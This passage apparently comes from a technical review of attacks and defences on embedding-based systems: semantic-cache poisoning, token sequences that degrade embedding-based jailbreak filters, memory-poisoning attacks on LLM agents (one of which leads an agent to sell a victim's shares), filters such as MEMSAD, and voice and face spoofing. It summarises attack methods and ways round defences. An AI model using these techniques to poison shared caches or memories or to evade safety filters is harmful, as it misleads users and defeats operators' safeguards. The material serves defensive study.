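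Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on wrong reuse. Let c be the probability that reusing a stored answer would be correct for a query, and let h be the probability that the query hits the cache. Then

Pr[reuse is wrong | hit] ≥ 1 − c/h

If reuse would be correct for a share c of all queries and a share h of them hit the cache, at most c/h of the hits are correct, because correct hits can't exceed c of all queries. With c at 45% and h at 60%, at most 0.45/0.60 = 75% of the hits are correct and at least 25% are wrong. At a hit rate of 100%, at least 55% of the hits are wrong, which is the share of unavoidable errors in Baral and colleagues' test.

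The bound is informative only when the cache answers more queries than it could answer correctly. At a hit rate of 40% in the same example, the bound is negative and rules nothing out. The bound also applies to a given mix of queries and doesn't measure what an attacker can achieve. A cache that makes very few accidental errors can still return a planted answer to a question an attacker has targeted.

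### Collisions with another user's question

Zhang and colleagues built an attack called CacheAttack, which adds text to a hostile instruction. A search program chooses text that makes the whole query more similar to the victim's question, and it penalizes unnatural wording that filters might flag. The hostile instruction stays in the query, so the model still follows it when writing the answer that the cache stores.

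The attack requires a cache that several users share and an encoder that the attacker can run. A freely available encoder will do, so the attacker doesn't need to know the cache's own encoder or threshold. The attacker can tell from response times whether a query hit the cache, because stored answers arrive sooner. In one version of the attack, the attacker tries every candidate on the target system and has to wait for old entries to expire between attempts. In the other, the attacker tests candidates on their own encoder first and sends only the promising ones to the target, which is faster and attracts less attention.

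The main experiment took 50 ordinary questions from Natural Questions, a public collection of search queries, and took hostile instructions from a set of 4,185. The table shows how often an ordinary question hit the planted entry in GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, and in the caching services of two cloud providers.

| Cache | Every candidate tried on the target | Candidates tried on a stand-in first |
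|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| AWS | 80.6% | 78.2% |

Without the attack, the hit rate was 0%. On GPTCache, the hostile content appeared in 81.1% and 77.1% of the responses. These figures are slightly lower than the cache hit rates because the model sometimes refused the instruction. The test used only 50 questions, so differences of a few points between systems mean little.

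The GPTCache test also used a fairly lenient gate, although Zhang and colleagues describe its threshold of 0.8 as conservative. The cache ran a small encoder from the e5 family, and Tacheny's comparison showed that the larger e5-base scores most sentence pairs at 0.8 or higher. The search may therefore have needed to raise the similarity only a little to get a hit.

The choice of stand-in encoder also affects the result. In a separate test, the researchers prepared queries on each of four small encoders and tried them against caches running each of the same four.

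| Encoder in the cache | Hit rate with the same encoder as stand-in | With the best other stand-in | With the worst other stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 93.4% | 80.1% (gte) | 50.7% (bge) |
| gte | 92.1% | 78.6% (MiniLM) | 56.1% (bge) |
| e5 | 94.0% | 86.9% (bge) | 54.2% (MiniLM) |
| bge | 93.1% | 81.7% (e5) | 49.8% (MiniLM) |

The main GPTCache experiment used bge as the stand-in for e5, and this mismatched pair had the highest hit rate. With MiniLM as the stand-in, an attacker would have hit e5 only 54.2% of the time. Keeping the encoder secret still gives limited protection, because even the worst pair worked about half the time and an attacker can prepare queries on several encoders.

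A planted entry can do more damage in an agent that caches its tool calls as well as its answers. On tasks adapted from a public tool-use benchmark, the attack hit the cache 90.6% of the time and reduced the share of correct answers from 87.0% to 3.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated an attack on an agent that gives investment advice and can place orders. In the normal run, a user asked for advice based on recent news, and the agent answered cautiously without trading. In the attacked run, the attacker first planted a cache entry whose response included an order to sell 5,000 shares in one company. A victim's question about market news then matched that entry, and the agent sold shares from the victim's account. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. The attack also depended on the agent letting a cached response trigger an order without checking again what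 the user wanted.

### Poisoning with ordinary language

An attacker can often produce a close match without optimising the text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, tested queries that contain the target question word for word, together with text that steers the model towards a chosen answer, such as false background information or a request to promote a brand. Including the question keeps the query close to it. This version requires no knowledge of the encoder or the threshold. A second version, for caches whose encoder is public, also adjusts the wording automatically to raise the similarity.

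The researchers made 500 attempts in each setting, each time with a random target question and 1,000 other queries in the cache. The ranges below cover three ways of steering the answer.

| Cache | Success without knowing the encoder | Success when the encoder is known |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache, text answers | 78–94% | 86–98% |
| GPTCache, generated images | 78% | 84% |
| AWS | 76–87% | not tested |
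| Microsoft Azure | 85–91% | not tested |
| Alibaba | 77–93% | not tested |

In the image test, the planted entry added a sportswear logo to pictures that users had requested without one.

Wu and colleagues also tested both attacks on reworded questions, generating 20 paraphrases of each of 20 target questions. On average, 95.7% of the paraphrases returned the attacker's answer after the simple attack, and 70.0% after the attack tuned to the encoder. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the tuning, which brings a query closer to the target's exact wording and so makes it a worse match for other wordings.

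Queries from honest users give a question some protection from attack. If the cache already holds an answer to a very similar question, the attacker's query may receive that answer and create no new entry. An honest user's entry can also outrank a planted one. The attack succeeded less often once the other cached queries' average similarity to the target exceeded about 0.8. Planted entries also expire, after ten seconds by default in Alibaba's service, so the attacker has to keep renewing them. Wu and colleagues estimate that maintaining one entry this way would cost about $0.90 a day.

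The cloud tests affected only the researchers' own installations. Alibaba confirmed the risk and said it would add a warning to its documentation. AWS and Microsoft acknowledged the report and were still investigating when the paper appeared.

### Salts, thresholds, filters and separate caches

A salt is a secret string that the cache adds to every query before computing the embedding. An attacker who doesn't know the salt has to optimise the query against slightly different embeddings from the ones the cache uses. Zhang and colleagues tested a salt of five random tokens (words or parts of words). The most effective placement lowered the hit rate on GPTCache by 21.0 percentage points, but the rate stayed above 60%. Salting works much better for passwords, because adding a salt changes a hash completely (the avalanche effect). In an encoder, a salt has mostly the same effect as a small change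 in wording, and both queries in a comparison contain it.

Raising the threshold lowered the hit rate too. Zhang and colleagues found a gradual decline as the threshold rose from 0.75 to 0.90. Wu and colleagues report that their success rate held steady until the threshold passed 0.95 and then dropped sharply. This is hard to reconcile with their own similarity measurements. Similarity averaged 0.87 for the simple attack, so a threshold of 0.90 should already have excluded many of those queries.

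Perplexity screening flags unnatural text by measuring its perplexity, or how improbable it is according to a language model. A string of unrelated words usually scores high. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring perplexity before the cache stores a query, so that a suspicious query never becomes an entry for other users. They compare the perplexity of attack queries with that of ordinary questions but report no detection rate. Their attack also penalises high perplexity during the search, which makes its queries harder to detect. When Wu and colleagues tried perplexity screening on their own attack, it caught nearly every hostile query, but on average only 22% of the queries it flagged were hostile.

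Wu and colleagues tested two other filters. One rewrites each query before the cache processes it, and the other uses a vote among three classifiers trained to detect malicious prompts. Both caught at least 95% of queries that openly told the model to ignore the question. They caught at most 56% of queries that steered the answer in other ways, because a request to introduce a brand or a paragraph of background looks harmless by itself.

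Giving each user a separate cache stops attacks across users, whatever the similarity score, because the cache returns a planted entry only to the account that created it. It also means fewer hits and more duplicate entries. Neither team measured the loss of hits, but Wu and colleagues note that one person rarely asks similar questions repeatedly, so the loss could be most of the saving. An operator could instead share a cache within one company or department, which would keep more of the hits, but anyone inside the group could still poison the cache for the others.

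### Checking the answer and the stored query

A cache can also test whether a stored answer fits the new question. Wu and colleagues propose calculating the answer's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is given the user's question, which should be high for an answer about the wrong mountain. In a test with 100 questions, the defence had F1 scores from 0.80 to 0.92. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and its maximum is 1. Many of the test questions had factual answers, which makes errors easier to detect. Wu and colleagues expect the check to miss manipulated answers to open questions, such as which headset is best, because a recommendation for an obscure brand reads like any other.

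*LaCache* tested this check against attacks optimised to read naturally. With the check set to keep 95% of honest hits, 41–72% of hostile entries still reached users. The paper's own defence generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer and compares them with the start of the stored one. The attacker can tune the query freely but has less control over the answer, which must carry the hostile content and resemble the correct reply. In the main tests, this defence cut the share of hostile entries that users could hit from 79–95% to at most 4%, but it also cut the hit rate for honest paraphrases from 95–100% to 85–93%. The defence took 50–109 milliseconds per check, depending on the setup.

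Attackers can get around this check by delaying the hostile content. When a query asked for the correct answer first, 17% of attempts succeeded, although most of these responses showed the victim the right answer before the wrong one. The mathematical guarantee in *LaCache* covers only hostile answers that clearly differ in meaning from the correct answer. A false answer can also closely resemble the true one. For example, "The Matterhorn is the highest mountain in the Alps" differs from the correct sentence about Mont Blanc only in the name, so their embeddings are likely to be close.

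*Similarity Is Not Validity* uses the stored query's text to recover information that the embedding loses. In the attacks it studied, a poisoned query combines something close to the victim's question with text that steers the answer. Deleting the steering text should therefore make the remainder more similar to the victim's question, whereas deleting part of an honest paraphrase usually makes it less similar. The defence, called Deletion Gain, tries many shortened versions s of the stored query k and compares them with the new query q:

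DG(k, q) = max cos(s, q) − cos(k, q)

Suppose a poisoned query has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the victim's question, and its best shortened version has 0.96. The gain of 0.05 counts as suspicious. If an honest paraphrase scores 0.93 and its best shortened version scores 0.90, the gain is −0.03.

Harmless additions, such as a request for a short reply, also produce a positive gain because they are as absent from the new question as a hostile instruction would be. On queries with such additions, Deletion Gain alone rejected 48–94% of valid hits. A second test, the Answer Check, looks for signs that the deleted text influenced the stored answer, such as words that appear in both but not in the new question. Using both tests reduced the rejection rate for these queries to 6–13%.

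### The defences compared

*Similarity Is Not Validity* compared defences on about 2,400 poisoned entries, with each defence tuned to reject about 5% of valid hits. The table shows the share of these entries that each defence blocked.

| Defence | Query with an optimised suffix | Question with a false answer attached | Fluent rewording of the question | Added time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 95.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% | none |
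| Secret salt | 100% | 61.4% | 37.5% | none |
| Perplexity | 42.5% | 2.4% | 4.6% | 79 ms |
| Language model judging each match | 100% | 69.5% | 72.3% | 4,440 ms |
| Comparison with the start of a fresh answer | 100% | 36.8% | 39.3% | 109 ms |
| Deletion Gain and Answer Check | 98.2% | 95.6% | 82.0% | 0.02 ms |

Salting blocked every optimised suffix in this comparison, although Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered the hit rate by at most 21 points. The threshold probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues left it at 0.8, while the threshold here was set higher, using valid hits, and blocked 95.5% of the same kind of attack even without salting. An optimised suffix often raises a query's score only just above a lenient threshold. The other two kinds of entry are harder to exclude because most of their text is about the victim's question.

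Checking the start of the answer also looks much worse in this comparison than in *LaCache*. The attached and reworded entries lead to plausible wrong answers, which that method's guarantee does not cover. Deletion Gain may also do worse in other people's tests, since its developers designed the fluent rewordings themselves. On a separate set of questions from Quora, Deletion Gain blocked 65% of poisoned entries, compared with 51% for a higher threshold.

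The developers tested the defence against attackers who knew about it. The most successful one knew the victim's exact question and optimised its query against Deletion Gain. It succeeded in 8.7% of attempts, compared with 58.7% against an undefended cache. Another attacker repeatedly revised its queries after seeing their Deletion Gain scores. The defence blocked only 33% of the entries in that test, but the attack succeeded only 2.5% of the time because queries that evaded the check rarely produced the hostile answer.

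The method assumes that the model answers any plain rephrasing correctly, so an attacker has to add something to get a false answer. It also assumes that the stored query contains everything the attacker wrote. If a cache stored only the last message of a conversation, the steering text could be in an earlier message, and the deletion test would miss it.

### Token sequences that shift many embeddings

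Attackers can reword a prompt to get it past a filter that looks for known attacks, but they have to reword each one separately. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, found a more general method that uses short token sequences to shift the embeddings of many different texts in a similar way.

The method exploits the narrow cone that Ethayarajh described. A token that pulls a text towards the cone's average direction makes that text more similar to texts in general. Other tokens push a text away from its original position, so it no longer resembles its paraphrases. The table shows the average effect of the strongest single token of each type. The paraphrase pairs are Wikipedia passages and their simplified versions.

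| Encoder | Two random texts, before and after | Text and its paraphrase, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-base | 0.71 → 0.79 | 0.96 → 0.89 |
| jina-embeddings-v2 | 0.62 → 0.73 | 0.94 → 0.84 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.36 → 0.45 | 0.90 → 0.76 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.95 → 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.97 → 0.34 |

These tokens don't automatically cause a false cache hit. With sentence-t5-base, they raise the average similarity between random texts only to 0.79, which would not pass a threshold of 0.85. *Sticking to the Mean* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identified 868 "sticky" tokens in 40 encoders and also found that they don't always raise the score. Repeating one tends to pull the similarity of two texts towards a value typical of the encoder. That makes the tokens more useful against a filter that flags high similarity, because a known attack may then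 score no higher than ordinary text. They can also damage ordinary search, and on one benchmark they reduced retrieval accuracy by more than 50% for some encoders.

Liang and colleagues tested safeguards that use an embedding to classify a prompt or a response as harmful. These safeguards use trained classifiers rather than direct comparison with a list of bad prompts, but they also depend on where the encoder places a text. Shifting a text's embedding can move it into a region where the classifier had little or no training data. With sentence-t5-base as the encoder, a single type of token brought three kinds of classifier close to random guessing.

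Some tokens found on one encoder also worked on others. On gte-Qwen2-7B, a much larger encoder, the safeguards initially had an AUROC of 0.86–0.88 for prompts and 0.78–0.83 for responses. The strongest token transferred from a smaller encoder reduced these to 0.43–0.69 and 0.25–0.33. A value below 0.5 means the safeguard tended to rate harmful text as safer than harmless text. The attack on the response filter works only if the model's answer also contains the token.

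The paper also shows commercial chatbots answering harmful requests that they had refused without the added tokens. These are individual examples without success rates, and they don't establish that the chatbots relied on embedding-based filters.

The main defence that Liang and colleagues propose is to subtract the average embedding m from each embedding e and scale the result back to length 1:

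e′ = (e − m) / ‖e − m‖

The subtraction removes the common direction that the tokens exploit. On sentence-t5-base, it undid most of the damage to the safeguards and made them more accurate on unaltered text. The encoder needs no retraining, but the correction changes the cosine similarities, so an operator has to apply it to every stored embedding and choose new thresholds. Liang and colleagues also recommend removing misspellings, markup and rare foreign fragments from the encoder's vocabulary, or resetting the values of those tokens and fine-tuning the encoder. They tested the subtraction against tokens found on the uncorrected embeddings, but an attacker who knew about it could repeat the search on the corrected ones.

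## Filters on what enters a memory store

A planted memory does harm only if the agent later retrieves it. Memory search favours entries similar to the current request, so the attacker has to write an entry similar to requests that users have not made yet. A filter can measure this similarity when the entry arrives and refuse it if it is unusually similar to what users ask. The attacker can get past the filter by making the entry less similar to users' queries, but the agent is then less likely to retrieve it.

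Useful memories also have to be close to future requests, however. The filter works only if hostile entries are noticeably closer than useful ones.

### Three attacks and the access they need

Researchers mostly test memory defences on three attacks, called AgentPoison, MINJA and InjecMEM.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) is the oldest attack and needs the most access. It assumes an attacker who can write records into the store, run the store's encoder and get a short trigger phrase into the victim's request. A search program chooses the trigger so that any request containing it falls in a small region of the embedding space, far from ordinary requests. The planted records contain the same trigger, so they are the closest matches for triggered requests, and other requests rarely retrieve them. On the agents of 2024, triggered requests retrieved a planted record 82% of the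 time and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time, although planted records made up less than 0.1% of the store.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack on agents whose users share one memory. The attacker needs no write access to the memory and only asks the agent questions. These questions lead the agent to write false reasoning itself, for example that one patient's data is now filed under another patient's number. The attacker shortens the misleading part of the questions step by step until the agent stores an ordinary question with the false reasoning attached. The agents stored 98.2% of the hostile records, and 76.8% of the victims' queries then produced the false reasoning.

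Retrieval in these agents compares only the questions, so MINJA's records have much the same embeddings as harmless ones. Dong and colleagues concluded that simple similarity filters cannot separate the two. Harmless queries offered some protection on one hospital database, where MINJA's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as their number rose from 25 to 100.

In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced the attack to a single message. One part contains many common terms from the target topic, so that the agent retrieves the message for later questions on that topic. The other part is a short string optimised to steer the language model, which requires the attacker to have the weights of the agent's model or a closely related one. On the memory system MemoryOS, the agent retrieved the planted message for 46.5% of questions on the topic, and 76.6% of those retrievals produced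 the attacker's answer, for an overall success rate of 35.6%.

Filters that inspect the text did little against InjecMEM. Three detectors of malicious instructions, each with a threshold of 0.5, lowered the retrieval rate only to 35–39%. A perplexity threshold strict enough to stop every planted message also blocked 71.8% of harmless ones.

According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), work on defences has focused on AgentPoison and MINJA, and much less on hostile text that enters memory through a tool, such as a web search.

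### Scoring a new memory against recent queries

*MEMSAD*, from May 2026, turns the attacker's bind into a filter. The system keeps a rolling list of recent queries. When a candidate memory arrives, the filter calculates its cosine similarity to each query and combines the highest value with the average:

score = ½ × highest cosine + ½ × average cosine

The highest value is meant to expose an entry aimed at one question, and the average an entry aimed at many. The filter also scores a reference set of harmless memories and finds their mean μ and standard deviation σ. It rejects the candidate if

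score > μ + κσ

where κ sets how strict the filter is. Suppose harmless memories have a mean score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.06. With κ at 2, the cutoff is 0.42. A candidate with a highest cosine of 0.72 and an average of 0.20 scores 0.46, so the filter rejects it.

With 200 memories in the store, different values of κ gave these results.

| κ | MINJA entries caught | InjecMEM entries caught | Harmless memories rejected |
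|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 80% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 60% | up to 5% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| 3.0 | 80% | 0% | 0% |

### What the theorem guarantees

The paper's main theorem is about a simpler detection score, the highest cosine alone. If the victim's question is the query in the list closest to the planted entry, this score is also the entry's retrieval score for that question. Any small, continuous shift of the embedding that lowers the detection score then lowers the retrieval score equally.

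The theorem extends to any detector whose score always rises with the retrieval score. If a detector lacks this property, some embeddings have a higher retrieval score than others but a lower detector score, and an attacker can aim for them.

A planted entry may still be retrieved after its retrieval score falls. Suppose an agent retrieves five memories, the planted one has a similarity of 0.72, and the fifth-best harmless one has 0.50. The attacker can lower the planted entry's similarity by more than 0.20 and the agent will still retrieve it. *MEMSAD* therefore guarantees detection only if the planted entry is also closer to the victim's question than every harmless reference memory, by more than κσ plus the calibration error. The proof also requires the question to be in the list of recent questions, so it doesn't cover a question that nobody has asked lately.

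The deployed filter also includes the average cosine in its score, which weakens the theorem. *MEMSAD* argues that the coupling holds as long as the two halves of the score don't strongly oppose each other, but this condition is not sufficient. In the example above, the attacker could keep the highest cosine at 0.72 while moving the entry away from the other recent queries. If the average fell from 0.20 to 0.10, the score would be 0.41 and the filter would accept the entry, even though it would be just as easy to retrieve for the target question.

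### Calibration and drift

The filter estimates its cutoff from N harmless examples, so the cutoff is slightly wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

σ × (1/√N + κ/√(2(N − 1))) × √(2 ln(4/δ))

With the 50 examples used in the main tests, κ at 2 and δ at 5%, the bound on the cutoff's error is about one standard deviation, so a cutoff meant to be two standard deviations above the mean could be anywhere from one to three above it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the filter would reject 16% of harmless memories with the cutoff at one standard deviation and 0.1% with it at three. The measured error was 0.027, below the bound of 0.044. Using 200 examples halves the bound. Unlike conformal calibration, this method doesn't limit the false alarm rate itself, only the error in the cutoff's position.

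When the scores of hostile and harmless memories overlap, more examples can't separate them. *MEMSAD* estimates that the two groups' average scores are 1.93 standard deviations apart for MINJA and 1.27 for InjecMEM. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible cutoff would still misclassify about 17% of an equal mix of harmless and MINJA entries, and about 26% of an equal mix of harmless and InjecMEM entries.

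The calibration queries also have to resemble real ones. When the calibration queries came from another subject area, the filter rejected 97.4% of harmless memories. Even well-matched queries led to false alarm rates of 9.0% and 13.8% in that test, whereas the main results show no false alarms.

If users' interests change, the list of recent queries has to keep up. A short list gives a noisy estimate, with an error of roughly σ/√m for m queries. A long list contains outdated queries, which adds an error of roughly mΔ if the typical score drifts by Δ per query. The two errors are equal when

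m = (σ/Δ)^(2/3)

For example, if σ is 0.04 and Δ is 0.00004, the best length is about 100 queries. If the drift were eight times as fast, the best length would be about 25 and the error would double.

This calculation assumes slow, natural drift. An attacker who can send queries could fill the list with unrelated ones until the victim's question drops off it, and then plant the memory. *MEMSAD* states that the guarantee fails if a hostile user shapes the query history.

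### The synonym gap

The theorem covers continuous shifts of an embedding, but an attacker edits words, which moves the embedding in discrete steps. If no synonym substitution moves it by more than ε, then r substitutions change the detection score and the retrieval score by at most rε each. With encoders trained on paraphrases, replacing a word with a synonym barely changes the embedding, so ε is only about 0.004 in these tests.

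The test attacker knew the filter's settings and chose from just over 60 pairs of synonyms.

| Attack | Words replaced per entry | Entries that evaded the filter | Change in similarity | Change in retrieval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 4.2 | 100% | −0.01 | 0 |
| MINJA | 3.8 | 80% | −0.02 | 0 |
| InjecMEM | 5.1 | 100% | −0.01 | 0 |

The encoder's insensitivity explains why retrieval didn't suffer, but it doesn't fully explain the evasion, because the detection score should hardly change either. Substitutions this small can only get an entry past the filter if it originally scored just above the cutoff. Many entries may not have needed the substitutions, since the filter missed 60% of MINJA's and 80% of InjecMEM's unaltered entries in the main test.

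Other results in *MEMSAD* conflict with these. In a second comparison, the filter still caught 80% of MINJA entries and every AgentPoison entry after synonym substitution, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

An extended version of the filter, MEMSAD+, also compares the frequency of short letter sequences in a new entry with their frequency in ordinary memories. This can help detect synonym substitution, because a synonym is spelled differently even when its embedding is nearly the same. The added check raised detection of InjecMEM from 20% to 60% for unaltered entries and from 0% to 40% after substitution. It made no difference for altered MINJA entries.

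### Detection rates and the combined defence

The main experiment used a store of 1,000 synthetic memories, set κ at 2, and compared the filter with three other checks. The first uses pattern rules to look for suspicious phrases. The second, a probe test, measures a candidate's average similarity to 16 fixed questions. The third rejects any memory that lacks a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that the system adds to legitimate memories.

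| Defence | AgentPoison caught | MINJA caught | InjecMEM caught | Harmless memories rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMSAD filter | 0% or 100% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Pattern rules | 60% | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Probe questions | 100% | 7% | 60% | 1% |
| Watermark | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Combined | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The two AgentPoison figures depend on the queries used for calibration. Chen and colleagues designed the trigger to move requests away from ordinary ones, so a planted record is far from every query in a normal history and the filter misses it. The filter catches every planted record if the history contains requests with the trigger, because the records are very close to those requests. A defender who has not yet seen the trigger should therefore expect the filter to catch 0% of planted records.

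The combined defence's perfect score depends largely on the watermark. According to the appendix of *MEMSAD*, the combination rejects an entry if the watermark check, the MEMSAD filter or the probe test flags it. The appendix attributes the detection of MINJA to the filter, because an agent that automatically stores its conversations would watermark the hostile records too. But the filter caught 40% of MINJA entries and the probes 7%, so without the watermark the combination could have caught at most 47%. For InjecMEM, the maximum would be 80%. The paper's main text defines the combination differently, as a weighted sum of the watermark, the pattern rules and the probes.

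The synthetic store also affects how dangerous the attacks look. Only 14% of the targeted queries retrieved a MINJA entry from it, and 7% an InjecMEM entry. In a store that included 82 real encyclopaedia passages, MINJA's rate rose to 58%, while InjecMEM's fell to zero. Even a low rate adds up because the entry stays in memory. A user who asks five relevant questions per session, each with an independent 7% chance of retrieving the entry, has a 92% chance of retrieving it at least once within seven sessions.

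Retrieving a poisoned memory does not always lead to harm. In a test with 50 queries per attack, an agent running GPT-4o-mini took a hostile action in 48% of cases under AgentPoison and in none under MINJA or InjecMEM. Mem0's service, which uses a language model to rephrase each memory before storing it, reduced AgentPoison's retrieval rate from 100% to zero but took about three seconds per entry.

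Tests on synthetic memories provide little evidence about false alarms in real conversations. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested several memory defences on long, harmless dialogues, though not an embedding filter like MEMSAD's. A language model that screened each message before storage blocked 0.4% of messages. A similar check at retrieval judged ten memories for each question and dropped 2.2% of them, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. A blind audit found 48 of 50 sampled drops unjustified, but answer accuracy did not measurably change.

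### Hubs

An attacker who doesn't know what users will ask can try to write a hub, an entry close to many queries. Hubs also occur naturally, as You's review describes. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) scans an existing store for entries that dominate the results of many searches, so a hostile hub can influence answers until the next scan finds it.

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, apply the test before a document enters the store. They keep 5,571 sentinel queries, which represent what users ask, and record how similar each one's tenth-best document is. A new document would enter a sentinel's top ten if its similarity exceeded that value. Its hub score is the share of sentinels for which this happens:

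h(d) = (number of sentinels whose top ten d would enter) / (number of sentinels)

The store held 100,000 documents, so the average document was in the top ten for about 0.56 sentinels. Pathak and Sharma set the threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of 5,000 randomly chosen harmless documents. The resulting threshold was 0.0007, or about four sentinels. The filter quarantines flagged documents for review. Scoring a document and updating the sentinels' records took about 3% of the time needed to add it to the store.

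The simulated attackers knew about the defence and optimised their hubs directly, although they targeted different queries from the sentinels. The filter caught every hub aimed at all subjects. The attackers also designed hubs to target one topic and be inconspicuous on others. The table shows how much this restriction weakened the attack.

| Queries on the target topic that retrieve the hub | Queries on all topics that retrieve it | Hubs caught |
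|---|---|---|
| 93% | 21.1% | 100% |
| 59% | 6.6% | 100% |
| 25% | 1.1% | 92.5% |
| 7% | about 0% | 35.5% |

Attackers here face a fairly consistent trade-off between escaping detection and reaching many people, since hubs that usually escaped reached few. Pathak and Sharma attribute this to embeddings lying in a narrow cone, where moving a document towards one topic's queries also moves it towards queries in general. Setting a separate threshold for each topic did not reliably help.

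These attackers could place an embedding wherever they liked, whereas a real attacker has to find text that produces that embedding. When hubs were made of actual tokens, the filter caught 91% of them on average over five runs and 79% in the worst run. It also did worse with the encoder e5-large, catching 58% of the topic hubs. A hub in a small, isolated subject area could evade the filter by dominating its topic without becoming visible elsewhere.

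The filter's main drawback is that it flags popular documents. It flagged 86% of natural hubs, the 1% of documents that appeared most often in search results, but only 1.1% of definitions and overviews. Natural and hostile hubs have similar scores, so a reviewer would need other evidence, such as the document's source, to tell them apart.

Pathak and Sharma do not cover attacks on a single question, or attacks that spread their influence over several documents that each score below the threshold. A document that enters only one sentinel's top ten scores 0.00018, about a quarter of the threshold, so the filter admits it. MINJA's records about one patient would probably pass for this reason, while InjecMEM's topic-wide passages behave more like hubs. The study tested neither attack, and it used document collections, not agent memories.

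Splitting an attack also defeats checks that read the text. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,227 cases and found that checks applied when a record is saved stopped many single false records. The checks failed much more often when the attacker divided the harm among several plausible records, or when a record took effect only in a later situation. In one example, the attack consists of three notes: the company has two software environments, the newer one is faster, and the newer one has a certain address. Only the address is false, so a filter that examines each note separately has little basis for rejecting any of them.

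## Imitated voices and faces

An attacker trying to fool a gate that recognises people has a fixed target to imitate, the owner's voice or face, whereas one poisoning a cache or a memory store has to predict what users will ask. The target is often public, since recordings and photographs of the owner may be online. NIST's limit on false matches doesn't cover deliberate imitation.

### Enrolment and comparison

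At enrolment, the system converts one or more samples of a person's voice or face into a stored template. At each later attempt, it scores a new sample x against the template and accepts the sample if the score reaches the threshold θ. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, describe three versions of this step for voices. Speaker verification compares the sample with one enrolled person, such as the customer that a caller to a bank claims to be. Open-set identification, which suits a voice assistant shared by a household, compares it with everyone enrolled:

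accept x as speaker i if S_i(x) is the highest score and S_i(x) ≥ θ; otherwise refuse

Closed-set identification has no threshold and always picks the best match. An assistant that used it to decide whose orders to follow would treat every visitor as a member of the household.

Recognising a speaker doesn't show that the speaker meant to approve anything. NIST makes this point about front-facing cameras, which can capture a face while the owner is using the device for something else. NIST therefore requires a separate action, such as a tap. An AI agent that listens continuously and treats a recognised voice as approval could act on a remark the owner made to another person.

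### What NIST requires

The current rules are in SP 800-63B-4, the volume of NIST's guidelines that covers authentication.

| Subject | Rule | Force |
|---|---|---|
| False matches | At most 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group | Required |
| False non-matches | Below 5% | Recommended |
| Accepted fakes of another person | Below 7% of attempts | Recommended |
| Spoof detection | For faces | Required |
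| Spoof detection | For fingerprints and irises | Recommended |
| Voice comparison | Not allowed | Required |
| Failed attempts in a row | 5, or 10 with spoof detection, then a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt | Required |
| Failed attempts before the biometric is disabled | 50, or 100 with spoof detection | Required |
| Non-biometric alternative | Always available | Required |

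NIST also requires a single fixed threshold for all users. The threshold must therefore be strict enough for the group with the highest false match rate, so the system rejects people in other groups more often than their own false match rate would require.

A stranger who used all 100 attempts would have about a 1% chance of a false match. A fake that passed 7% of the time would have a 52% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts were independent. A mask that fails once will probably fail again, so the real chance may be lower. The waiting times add only 45 minutes to all 100 attempts. The attacker would also need the owner's physical authenticator.

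### Fakes shown to the sensor

A presentation attack plays a recording of the owner to a voice gate, or shows a photograph or mask of the owner to a face gate. The score can be high because the sample comes from the owner, so a spoof detector has to pick up traces of the loudspeaker, paper or mask.

*Who is Real Bob?* includes a replay test of this kind, although its main subject is altered recordings. The researchers played unaltered recordings of enrolled speakers through a portable loudspeaker to a system with no spoof detection, to see how the equipment affected recognition. The system accepted every recording played from up to 1 metre away, 90% from 4 metres and 68% from 8 metres.

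Asking the speaker to read out a new phrase stops an attacker who plays an old recording, which contains only what the owner once said, but not one who uses a cloned voice to generate the requested phrase.

### Signals injected behind the sensor

An attacker can also bypass the sensor and feed a digital signal directly into the software, which leaves no trace of a mask or loudspeaker. On a telephone call, the attacker doesn't need to break into anything, because the caller controls the microphone and the service receives only the signal.

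*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a public challenge that covers cloned speech injected into a phone line. The contributors who made the fakes tuned their cloning systems against stand-in speaker verifiers and spoof detectors. The organisers' own verifier had an equal error rate of 5% with ordinary impostors and a much higher rate with the fakes.

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested three voice-cloning systems against a verifier with a false acceptance rate of 0.01%. The clones, made from 10 to 30 minutes of the target's speech, often passed. Their average cosine similarity to the target exceeded 0.55, while genuine recordings of the same speaker typically score 0.6 to 0.8. A threshold high enough to reject nearly all the clones would fall within the range for genuine recordings. According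 to the paper, attackers could easily compromise the voice systems that millions of people use, but the test used a research model rather than a bank's service, which has other checks.

Cloning can work with much less speech. In *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025), the researchers made some clones from a single sentence, and every clone scored above 0.70 on the verifier they used. Scores from different verifiers aren't comparable, so this doesn't mean these clones were better than the others.

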